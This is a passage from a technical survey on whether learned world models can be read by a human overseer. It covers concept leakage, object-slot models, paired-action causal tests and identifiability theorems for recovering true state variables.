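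Such codes are compact and convenient for search, because a program can check whether two states are identical by comparing bits. But people can't read them any more easily than LeWorldModel's 192 decimals, unless a proof of recovery matches each bit to a real variable.

### What the second decimal can hide

Naming the concepts doesn't guarantee readability either. Suppose a learned network replaces CGWM's written rules, as it would have to on a real robot. Red doors shut behind the agent and blue doors stay open. The two colours are equally common, and colour is not on the concept list. The camera image is poor, and the best estimate for "door open" is 0.825 whatever the colour.

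The encoder could give 0.81 for red doors and 0.84 for blue ones. This raises the concept loss (a cross-entropy) by about 0.0008. The predictor can then learn that any value below 0.825 means a red door, which lowers its loss on whether the door will shut by up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. That reduction is nearly 900 times the increase in concept loss, so training will favour this encoding unless the concept loss has a very large weight. A person who reads 0.81 or 0.84 sees that the door is probably open and has no reason to suspect that the number also encodes its colour.

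This is leakage, and it also means that a correct edit by the overseer can make the forecast worse. If the overseer can see that a red door is open and changes 0.81 to 1, the predictor treats the door as blue and predicts that it will stay open. CGWM's written rules have no weights that could learn such a code, which may be their most underrated advantage.

### Measuring leakage in classifiers

Nearly everything known about leakage comes from image classifiers, not world models. A concept bottleneck classifier first predicts concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes a label, such as the species, from those predictions. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

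$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ give about the label $y$ beyond what the true concepts $c$ already give. $H$ stands for the remaining uncertainty. In the door example, knowing that the door is open leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it will shut, and the decimals remove it, so the leakage is one bit. For real models, one has to train two classifiers to estimate the two uncertainties. With small synthetic datasets some of the estimates came out negative, which no true amount of information can be.

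Accuracy scores can miss leakage completely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) compared two classifiers of simple 3D scenes that both predicted every concept and label correctly. It then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should change nothing. One classifier kept the best accuracy possible from those concepts. The other, trained with a tenth of the weight on the concept loss, fell 67 percentage points short of it. Failing this test shows that a model has leaked, but passing doesn't rule leakage out.

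Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 removes the decimals. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage when the concepts were rounded and the concept encoder was trained separately from the classifier that uses its output. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounded concepts still leaked, though less. Systematic mistakes could cause such leakage, for example if the encoder labels every open red door as closed.

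### Should the leak be closed?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training objective is at fault. It requires a latent variable $z_j$ to predict concept $c_j$ but does not stop $z_j$ from encoding other information, in principle even the whole image. The paper adds a penalty that makes $z_j$ predictable from $c_j$ alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls $z_j$ towards 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, while the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A small difference like the one between the two door colours would incur a penalty and be hidden by the noise.

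The clearest result comes from a set of images in which the model had to name an object's shape. The listed concepts were other properties of the scene and gave little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck still got the shape right 99.9% of the time, so nearly all of its success must have come from leakage. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%. Accuracy fell less when the concepts were more informative, for example from 77.6% to 73.5% in naming bird species. But the penalty hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

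Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy as a defect, since it shows that the model relies less on information outside the list. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that the lower accuracy makes the models useless in practice, because real concept lists are almost never complete. He instead proposes a separate residual channel $R$ for whatever the list leaves out. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the residual must contain the information about the label $Y$ that the concepts $C$ lack, so that $I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C)$, where $X$ is the image. Second, the information a concept contributes to the label must be in the part of the latent that a person changes when correcting that concept.

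He trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 free units. He added a loss for mistakes that remain after all the named concepts are set to their true values. The classifier identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without the free units, and recognized the concepts about as well. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the most weight for a species.

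The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Almudévar and colleagues also propose a separate variable for the remainder as future work. But in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that even with a residual, correcting a concept can do arbitrarily great harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. This happens because the classifier has learned to interpret the residual together with the concept values the encoder usually produces, including its mistakes, and a correction changes the concept values but not the residual.

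They then corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the fully corrected model did slightly better than the uncorrected one, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where it did worse. This matters for an overseer who checks only three of the fifty concepts, because they stop partway through an order. Adding a loss that penalizes harmful corrections reduced the share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was usually small, though it was greater when the concept list left out more.

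### Reading a plan that has a residual

With a residual, each predicted latent for the cup-pushing arm might contain twenty named concepts and a hundred free numbers. The overseer could see "glass upright" change from 1 to 0 at the third step while "cup touches glass" stays at 0. That is enough to stop the push, but it doesn't explain why the glass falls. The cause might be a cable that the arm drags across the table and that only the residual represents. If the glass were not on the list of concepts, the residual alone could represent its fall, and the overseer would be no better off than with a side head.

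The free numbers can affect which plan a planner chooses if it measures distance over the whole latent, just as the shadows in the goal photograph can. Writing the goal as a formula over named concepts, as in CGWM, at least keeps the free numbers out of the score.

Still, if a concept list is incomplete, a labelled residual is better than letting the decimal values of named concepts carry extra information, because people know where the unnamed information is. They can also estimate how much it matters by training the model with and without the residual. In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment, the difference was about 26 percentage points of accuracy. None of these studies made that comparison for a world model, where the residual at one step feeds into the named concepts at the next.

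## Do object slots make a world model easier to inspect?

A concept list has to be written before training, so an object that nobody listed, such as a glass, has no place of its own in the latent. Object slots avoid this by dividing the latent into several vectors. Training without labels encourages each vector to represent one object, so the glass can get a slot even if nobody planned for it. Zidan and colleagues describe such latents as more interpretable than a single vector, a common opinion in this literature. This is plausible, but it depends on how cleanly the slots separate the objects and how much a person can read from a slot that holds a single object.

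### How slots divide up an image

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An image network first computes a feature vector $x_n$ for each small patch of the picture. The slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ start as random draws from one Gaussian distribution. Each patch then divides its attention among the slots:

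$$A_{nk} = \frac{\exp\big(f(x_n)\cdot g(s_k)/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(f(x_n)\cdot g(s_l)/\sqrt{D}\big)}, \qquad u_k = \frac{\sum_n A_{nk}\, v(x_n)}{\sum_n A_{nk}} .$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $v$ are learned linear maps into $D$ dimensions. A patch's shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. A small recurrent network updates each slot by combining its old value with $u_k$, the average of the patches weighted by the slot's shares. The model usually does this three times.

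Suppose a patch on the glass matches three slots with scores of 2, 0 and 0. The slots' shares of the patch are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the other patches on the glass are split in the same way, the first slot moves towards the features of the glass and matches them better in the next round. If its score for the patch rose to 4 and the others stayed at 0, its share would be 0.96.

A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture $\hat x_k$ and a mask. At every pixel, a softmax makes the masks $M_k$ add up to 1, and the full image is

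$$\hat x = \sum_k M_k \odot \hat x_k .$$

Training compares $\hat x$ with the real image. In simple rendered scenes, the masks grouped pixels almost exactly as the true objects did.

Real video is harder, and newer models usually reconstruct the features of a pretrained network such as DINOv2 instead of colours. People can still look at the masks, but each object's appearance is now a grid of feature vectors. The masks are also coarse. A typical encoder divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into 16 by 16 patches, so if the image shows a metre of table, each patch covers about six centimetres. An outline at that resolution would hardly show whether the cup clears the glass by two centimetres.

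The decoder also affects what a slot contains. According to *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), decoders without access to the rest of the image force each slot to store its object's absolute position. Other designs produce slots that do not depend on position. These are useful for recognizing a cup anywhere on the table, but a predictor given only these slots could not forecast where the cup will go.

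### Moving the slots forward

The predictor has to move each object and account for the others. ObjectZero, a model that Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, present, does this with two small networks:

$$\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1} = \mathrm{node}\Big(s^i_t,\ a_t,\ \sum_{j\neq i} \mathrm{edge}(s^i_t, s^j_t, a_t)\Big).$$

The edge network computes the influence of object $j$ on object $i$, and the node network combines these influences with object $i$'s own state and the action. Many other models use a transformer, in which the slots exchange information through attention. In both cases, the computation grows with the number of ordered pairs of slots, which rises from 12 for four slots to 380 for 20.

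Someone overseeing the cup-pushing arm could decode every slot in a rollout and watch one outline travel around another. This is easier to follow than 192 numbers that mix the objects together, as long as each outline belongs to the same object throughout. Slot attention doesn't ensure this, because the slots have no fixed order. Many video models therefore start each frame's slots from the previous frame's, but a slot can still switch to a different object when one object passes in front of another.

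*Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues, 2024) introduces SlotContrast, which adds a loss that pulls each slot towards its own value in the next frame and pushes it away from all other slots in the training batch. On synthetic videos with up to 11 everyday objects, this loss improved two common measures of slot quality. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) rose from 49.7 to 69.3. It measures how well the masks group object pixels into the true objects, with 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect match. Mean best overlap (mBO) rose from 27.4 to 32.7. It takes the best-matching mask for each object and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. The video versions of both measures score all frames together, so a slot that switches objects lowers the score.

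Manasyan and colleagues also decoded predicted slots, as an overseer would need to do. Given 14 frames, a separately trained predictor forecast the slots for the next 10, and the decoded masks had an FG-ARI of 63.8 but an mBO of only 26.1. FG-ARI ignores the background, so it doesn't penalize a mask for including a wide margin of table around a cup. Such masks can show roughly which object goes where, but they are a poor guide to contact because the outlines of a cup and a glass will meet before the objects do.

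Even a perfect mask doesn't name its object, so the overseer has to recognize the glass from its outline or its decoded picture. The slot is an unlabelled vector, often of 128 numbers, and the overseer needs a probe to find out whether the glass is cracked or how fast it is sliding. Slots do make it possible to use fewer probes, because they all share the same format. Locatello and colleagues trained one small network to read the properties of the object in any slot, and matched its predictions to the labelled objects regardless of order.

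### Do better slots make better plans?

Replacing image patches with slots can lower a world model's success rate. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested this on Push-T, using the same frozen DINOv2 features throughout. DINO-WM, which predicts 196 patch vectors, succeeded in 91.3% of trials. With slots and the same type of predictor, success fell to 60.7%. A JEPA-style predictor that fills in all the future slots jointly raised it to 76.0%.

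The full model, C-JEPA, reached 88.7%, and the remaining gap of 2.7 points is small enough to be chance. During training, C-JEPA hides some objects' slots in every frame of the recorded history except the first, which identifies the hidden objects. The predictor has to infer the hidden slots from the other objects and from the robot's actions and position, as well as predict the future. C-JEPA's input is about 1% the size of DINO-WM's, and planning 50 trials took 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

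Hiding objects also helped on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. A separate network answered the questions from the slots. On counterfactual questions, such as what would happen without one of the objects, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 68.8% when training hid four of the seven slots. With a different slot encoder, hiding two was best, and hiding four made the model worse than hiding none.

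C-JEPA plans well even though its slots are bad. Its encoder, VideoSAUR, splits objects between slots and mixes them with the background. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether slot quality matters for planning. They saved SlotContrast encoders at several stages of training and trained a world model on each, using the same predictor design and planner. They tested each model on 50 goals and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

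On Push-T, planning success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO. The gains levelled off at high quality. On Cube they levelled off much earlier, partly because the large robot arm dominates both measures while the small cube, which decides success, hardly counts. (Random actions already succeed in 48% of Cube trials, which leaves less room for differences.)

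These correlations are high, but the encoders differ in training time, and longer training could improve more than a slot's outline. Without the extra help from C-JEPA, VideoSAUR reached 74.7%, compared with 84.7% for the best SlotContrast encoder. This agrees with the trend, but it is only a partial check because SlotContrast also used the newer DINOv3 features.

Nazirjonov and colleagues then varied how many slots they hid during training and whether the model also received proprioception, the robot's own measurements of its position. The table gives success rates on Push-T.

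| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Hiding slots helped only the weak encoder, and only when the model received proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own body). Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the predictor then uses these measurements as a shortcut instead of learning how the visible objects interact. This fits Nam and colleagues' result, since their model also received proprioception.

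Of the two models with an 85.3% success rate, one has separate slots for the agent and the block, while the other has slots that cut across both. Good planning is therefore no evidence that the masks make sense, so an overseer has to look at them.

### Robustness mostly comes from the features

Supporters of slots also expect them to help when a scene changes. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested their best slot model, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel on altered versions of both tasks, without retraining. When they changed the colours of objects in Push-T, the slot model kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. All three did poorly with a new background colour, and LeWorldModel did worst. Every model failed with new object shapes, presumably because a different shape responds differently to a push.

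On Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWorldModel performed fairly well with new colours and cube sizes, but a different background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate to close to that of random actions.

DINO-WM has no slots, so slots cannot be the main reason for this robustness. DINO-WM and the slot model both use a frozen, pretrained encoder, whereas LeWorldModel learned its encoder from the task's recordings alone. The slot model's small lead over DINO-WM might come from its slots or its newer features. Nazirjonov and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about pretraining.

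### Policies that reach the cube but cannot lift it

The evidence is less favourable for agents that learn a policy. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) introduces DLPWM, a model that represents a scene with particles instead of slots. Each particle has separate entries for position, depth, size and transparency, and a vector for the rest of its appearance. This should suit an overseer better than an ordinary slot, because the overseer can read the position without a probe.

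DLPWM reconstructed images about as well as DreamerV3 or better, and its predictions over 15 steps were about equally accurate. But its policy earned less reward. The policy learned to reach for a cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

Ferraro and colleagues looked for the cause in 39 contacts between the arm and the cube. The cube's position, size and appearance in the latent began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it, although a real cube doesn't move or grow when a gripper comes near. The arm may have covered part of the cube in the image. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that these changes confuse the policy, and propose also giving it a running average of each particle, but they haven't tested this. The experiment used two training runs and the two models differed in many ways, so it doesn't establish that object-level latents hurt policies in general. The result is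 still worrying for inspection, because an overseer most needs an accurate position when two objects are about to touch.

In other tasks, models with slots did better. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, a model with slots that navigates among obstacles using a first-person camera. Its mean return over eight tasks was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, 8.4 for TWM (a transformer world model without slots) and 3.7 for TD-MPC2. In a task that required pushing an object to a goal, STICA succeeded in 33% of trials and DreamerV3 in 16%.

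In an ablation on two of the navigation tasks, a version of STICA with slots but without its other additions was only marginally better than TWM. Much of STICA's gain over TWM came from causal attention, which gives each slot a learned score and scales the slot's influence on the policy and value networks accordingly. Causal attention needs separate slots, so slots may have helped indirectly.

Results are similar for agents that plan with tree search. ObjectZero uses the code and most of the settings of EfficientZeroV2, a descendant of MuZero, but replaces the single latent with slots and the convolutional networks with graph networks. The two performed about equally at reaching for an object and at lifting a block. ObjectZero also beat most of the other agents with slots. This is one of the more closely matched comparisons available, and it indicates that slots neither clearly help nor clearly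 hurt performance.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) presents COMET, a later tree-search agent. Averaged over eight varied tasks, COMET scored higher early in training than its baselines with and without slots. It did best in simple scenes with one target and several distractors. Its results on block lifting and cube pushing were only moderate, probably because the encoder sometimes merged the cube and the background into one slot. An overseer would then have no separate outline for the object the task is about.

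### Do the slots show which objects interact?

The predictor passes information between slots, but its attention weights don't necessarily show which objects affect which. Nishimoto and Matsubara show that STICA's value network attends almost only to the goal object, and they describe the influences in pictures of this attention as interpretable by humans. The pictures show what the value network uses, but not what will happen to the objects. The COMET paper, which borrows the mechanism, warns that its "causality scores" are learned relevance weights and not measured causal effects. Kim makes the general point that dividing a state into objects is different from modelling how an intervention changes them.

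Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, measured the difference. They restore a simulator to the same saved state, run it once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and record what changes:

$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing} .$$

The two runs differ only in the action, so $\Delta z$ is the action's effect. The experiment used an artificial system of four objects that influence one another in a ring, plus three irrelevant slots. One model had to pick the single slot where each action enters. In training, the irrelevant slots were correlated with the action, and the model picked one of them in every test case. With labels derived from the paired runs, it picked the right object in 99.95% of cases.

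The links between objects followed the same pattern. The model has gates that control which slots can influence which. The gates' score for separating real links from false ones was 0.62 without link labels and 0.98 with labels from the paired runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prediction error did not show any of this, and the most accurate predictor in the comparison had no component for where an action enters.

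Resani and Shi also applied C-JEPA's training method to C-JEPA's own slots on Push-T. The resulting model's predictions were no better than chance at identifying which slots respond to an action, and training on paired effects raised that score by 0.21. C-JEPA's gains on counterfactual questions are therefore weak evidence that it correctly identifies which objects interact. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on scenes where the interactions are known.

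Once the model is trained, an overseer could make the same comparison without a simulator by running the predictor twice, once with the proposed push and once with no movement. If the glass's slot differs between the two rollouts, the model predicts that the push affects the glass. The overseer doesn't need to read attention weights. However, the training method requires a simulator that can return to an exact state, and a real table can't be reset that precisely.

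Long time steps can also hide which object hit which. If the cup hits the glass and the glass hits a plate between two frames, the data look the same as if the cup had hit both. In a ring of six objects, Resani and Shi's score for recovering direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.549 when two stages of the chain happened within one observed step. The planners in Nazirjonov and colleagues' study predict five movements at a time, so a fast collision could easily fall within a single step.

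### Can people read the slots?

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people can read slots. Most papers come no closer than *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (2025), which decodes the slots that a robot model predicts for the next step and prints them beside the real outcome so that readers can judge the match themselves.

In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) tested how well a language model, rather than a person, could read slots. They trained it to answer questions about photographs from seven slots per photograph. With the best slots, it answered 58.3% of one standard set of questions correctly, compared with 61.8% with 196 patch vectors from DINOv2 and 40.3% with random noise in place of the image. The seven slots therefore preserved most of the useful information.

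Singh and colleagues also point out that a correct answer can come from the wrong slot, for instance when information about one object has spread over several. They therefore find the slots that most influenced an answer and give credit only to the extent that those slots' masks cover the right objects. The same check would be sensible when a language model answers an overseer's questions about a plan. If its answer that the glass stays upright depends mainly on the slot for the table, the glass may have no reliable slot of its own. However, Singh and colleagues tested only slots from real photographs, not predicted ones.

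## When can theory guarantee that a latent variable matches one variable of the world?

Slots separate objects, but a person still can't look up what the numbers inside a slot mean. Labels can give those numbers meanings, through a grounding loss or a concept list, if somebody chooses and measures the quantities in advance. Researchers in one branch of statistics study when training without labels must recover the true variables. A model is identifiable if every solution that minimizes the training loss recovers those variables, up to an ambiguity stated in the proof. How much this helps an overseer depends almost entirely on the size of that ambiguity.

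Here $z$ denotes the true variables and $\hat z$ the latent. The weakest guarantee is $\hat z = f(z)$ for some invertible function $f$. The latent then keeps all the information in $z$, but recovering $z$ may take a large network. A stronger guarantee is $\hat z = Az$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, or $\hat z = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). A linear probe can then recover every variable exactly. The strongest is $\hat z_i = \pm z_{\pi(i)}$, where $\pi$ is a reordering. Each latent number is then one variable of the world, and only the order and the signs are unknown.

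Part of a latent can have a stronger guarantee than the whole. A theorem in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) covers a latent with one block that training aligns with physical factors. Under this theorem, the whole latent recovers the state up to an invertible map, and the block matches the factors up to a linear map plus a constant.

### A cup and a lamp, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose a scene has two independent variables, the cup's position $p$ and the brightness of the lamp $l$, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The encoder happens to learn

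$$u = \frac{p+l}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{p-l}{\sqrt2}.$$

A linear probe can still recover both variables by computing $p = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $l = (u-v)/\sqrt2$. It scores an R² of 1 on both, so the latent is perfectly readable by the usual test. But raising $u$ by 1 while holding $v$ fixed moves the cup by 0.71 and brightens the lamp by 0.71. If $u$ rises from 0 to 1.41 during a rollout, the cup may have moved by two standard deviations, the lamp may have brightened by two, or each may have changed by one.

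In this example, looking at $v$ would be enough to answer the question. But with 192 variables, a random rotation spreads each of them over all 192 latent numbers, and the correlation between a latent number and any one variable is typically about 0.07. A probe can still undo the mixing for a quantity with labels, but the overseer has no labels to fit a probe for a quantity that nobody thought to list, such as the state of a glass.

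### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Machine-learning researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers follows one variable of the world. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that, without further assumptions, training the latent's numbers to be statistically independent on unlabelled images is not enough to achieve this, as many had once hoped it would be. For any set of two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible recodings mix all the variables but leave their joint distribution unchanged. A model built on the mixed variables can therefore generate the same images, with the same frequencies, as a model built on the original ones, so researchers cannot tell the two models apart from images alone, however many they have.

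For Gaussian variables, the rotation above is such a recoding. For other distributions, we can build one by converting each variable to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotating, and converting back.

Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models, covering six popular methods, six strengths of regularization, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They left open the possibility of success, since real scenes may have structure that a method can exploit. Newer theorems give assumptions about structure that would be enough to guarantee a match, including one about how the world changes over time and another about which parts of the image each variable affects.

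### Slow change recovers the state up to a rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, use the assumption about time. LeJEPA is the training method that LeWorldModel extends to actions. They assume that the state consists of $N$ independent standard Gaussian variables, and that from one moment to the next it changes by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta ,$$

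where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly things change. A camera turns the state into an image, perhaps in a very nonlinear way. Let $h$ be the combined map from the true state through the image to the latent. Training solves

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal N(0,I_N).$$

The theorem is that this loss is always at least $2(1-\rho)N$ and equals $2(1-\rho)N$ only if $h(z)=Qz$ for a rotation or reflection $Q$.

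The proof works because bending a variable makes it change faster. Any latent number splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of its variance. Its correlation between the two moments is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho .$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear part keeps a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic part 0.81 and a cubic part 0.73. Any nonlinearity therefore raises the loss, and the only linear maps that satisfy the Gaussian constraint are rotations and reflections. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean and bounded the error when training stops short of the optimum. At $\rho = 0.9$, an excess loss of 0.018 allows a total squared error of at most 0.11 when each variable has a variance of 1. In synthetic tests with up to 2,048 variables, linear probes recovered the state with an R²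 above 0.999.

No test on the latent's distribution can detect the rotation, because the density of $p$ and $l$ depends only on $p^2+l^2$, which equals $u^2+v^2$. Watching the latent change over time doesn't help either, because under the assumed dynamics $u$ and $v$ drift at the same speed as $p$ and $l$, with equally independent noise. If the lamp changed more slowly than the cup, someone could use the difference in speed to separate them afterwards, but the theorem assumes that everything changes at the same speed.

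### Finding the rotation in the pixels

In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) therefore look at how the image responds to each latent number. They define a variable's dependency footprint as the set of pixels it can affect. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the cup can appear in 40 of them, and the lamp brightens all 100. If each pixel that a variable can affect counts as one dependency, the true variables have 140 in total. If they are mixed by a rotation of 45 degrees, or of any angle that isn't a multiple of 90, both latent numbers affect all 100 pixels and the total rises to 200, so the correct rotation is the one with the fewest dependencies.

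Let $D(z) = \partial x/\partial z$ be the Jacobian, a table showing how fast each pixel in the image $x$ changes with each variable. Multiplying the latent $h(z)$ by a rotation $R$ gives a candidate latent $\tilde z = R\,h(z)$, and DSReg searches for the $R$ that leaves the fewest nonzero entries in $\partial x/\partial\tilde z$. Given the linear result above, Zheng and colleagues prove that every such $R$ recovers the individual variables up to order and sign, under two conditions.

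One condition is Structural Diversity, which means that no two variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as the lamp's footprint contains the cup's. Earlier theorems of this type did not allow one footprint to contain another, so they did not cover most kinds of lighting.

The other condition rules out cancellation. Suppose the cup could appear in 80 of the 100 pixels, and those 80 depended on the cup and the lamp only through the sum $p+l$. Then $v$ would affect only the other 20. The mixture would have 120 dependencies, compared with 180 for the true variables, so the search would select the mixture. Some nonlinearity in the image prevents this. In synthetic tests, recovery passed 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 once about a tenth of each pixel's response was nonlinear.

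Nobody has the camera's Jacobian, so the practical method estimates it. It picks a set of latents as anchors (128 in the standard small experiments), finds the nearest neighbours of each, and fits a linear regression of the pixels on the latent within each neighbourhood. This gives a local table $B_a$ for each of the $m$ anchors. Gradient descent then searches for the rotation that minimizes

$$\frac1m\sum_{a=1}^{m}\|B_a R^\top\|_1 ,$$

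the average sum of absolute entries, which replaces the count because a count has no useful gradient. The method uses no labels and trains no decoder.

### How well it works

The main score pairs each latent number with one true variable and averages the correlations. Each test below compares the same frozen encoder before and after the rotation.

| Test | Before | After | R² of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
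| Eight coloured parts that vary in intensity | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.918 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| 3DShapes, a standard set of rendered scenes | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.861 |

Rotating the latents doesn't change the probe's R², because a rotation loses no information. Methods that use only the latents' distribution did no better than a random rotation. On a synthetic state, three of them scored between 0.62 and 0.64, a random rotation scored 0.64, and DSReg scored 0.90.

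Another test, closer to what an overseer would do, uses a handful of labelled examples to pick the single latent number that best follows a variable, then reads the variable from that number alone. Before the rotation, the R² was −0.08 for the coloured parts and −0.14 for the moving objects, worse than always guessing the average. Afterwards it was 0.88 and 0.90. The rotation helped monitoring less. With encoders trained on pixels, a simple monitor's score for spotting transitions in which one variable had jumped implausibly rose from 0.995 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

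DSReg can be applied to an already trained model. On 3DShapes, fitting the rotation after training scored 0.921, and fitting it during training scored 0.906. The rotation leaves the planner's distances unchanged, so the agent plans just as well. This kind of readability therefore doesn't require a change to training, unlike the readability that a reconstruction loss or a concept bottleneck provides. But a rotation can only separate information that the latent already contains. Yan and colleagues fitted probes to LeWorldModel and found almost no trace of the gripper's orientation, which no rotation can recover.

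### The smallest model may be unreadable

A rotation has no downside because it only redescribes the same latent, but shrinking the model can have one. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models as test environments for AI agents. Its world model is a machine with a set of memory states that only has to give the right probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions.

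Merging states that behave identically shrinks such a machine, but some machines remain larger than necessary. Rosas and colleagues show that a linear transformation can always remove the remaining redundancy, provided that the "probabilities" of the states may be negative. A machine with two states might then be in the condition $(1.2, -0.2)$. The numbers add up to 1, and the predicted outcomes have correct probabilities. But a probability of 1.2 that a cup is upright makes no sense, and no one can run the machine state by state to see an example of what might happen. The loss of interpretability, unlike the reduction, is not a theorem, but the argument for it is convincing.

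Theory offers a stronger guarantee for models whose state depends only on the past. The smallest such model that predicts perfectly, called the ε-transducer, is unique up to the naming of its states, which is a kind of identifiability. It puts two histories into the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions. For example, a cup that the arm pushed away and put back is in the same state as one that the arm never touched, if nothing later depends on the difference. However, each state describes the whole scene, so an overseer would still have to work out which states include a broken glass. The guarantee also requires exact prediction, which trained networks only approximate.

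### Do real scenes meet the conditions?

Structural Diversity fails in some scenes that seem ordinary. If a cup can slide anywhere on a table, moving it left or right changes the pixels where the cup can be, and so does moving it towards or away from the camera, so its two coordinates have the same footprint. The positions of a cup and a glass also share a footprint if each can reach every part of the table. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the real world might not produce identical footprints, but their own moving objects avoid the problem because each has its own lane and only one coordinate. When footprints do coincide, DSReg still separates the pair from everything else but leaves the two mixed with each other. The practical method may do better than the theorem, because at any given moment a sideways movement mostly changes the cup's left and right edges. The natural test is dSprites,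 a set of images in which one shape moves both ways. DSReg scored only about 0.60 there, but the encoder had kept so little in linear form (an R² of about 0.53) that the score is weak evidence about the effect of shared footprints.

The assumption of a Gaussian world is hard to meet because it also covers how people collect the data. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of Reacher's two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process, the R² between the latent and the true angles reached 0.95. When the frames came from an agent pursuing goals, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half of the latent's variance. With neighbouring frames, a linear probe recovered one joint with an R² of 0.71 and the other not at all. With frames eight steps apart, it recovered both with an R² of about 0.8. Robot recordings usually come from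 robots performing tasks, so goal-directed data is the typical case. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, which is easy in a simulator but riskier for a real robot near breakable objects.

A gripper's angle cannot be a Gaussian variable, because a full turn brings it back to where it started. Klindt and colleagues proved that, among worlds with independent variables, stable statistics and additive noise, only the Gaussian distribution has their guarantee. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) shows that other distributions also have it when variables may lie on curved spaces. If the true state is spread evenly over a sphere and training pushes the latent towards the same distribution, every optimal encoder again recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. A target distribution of the wrong shape distorts the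 latent, so the designer has to know the geometry of the scene before training.

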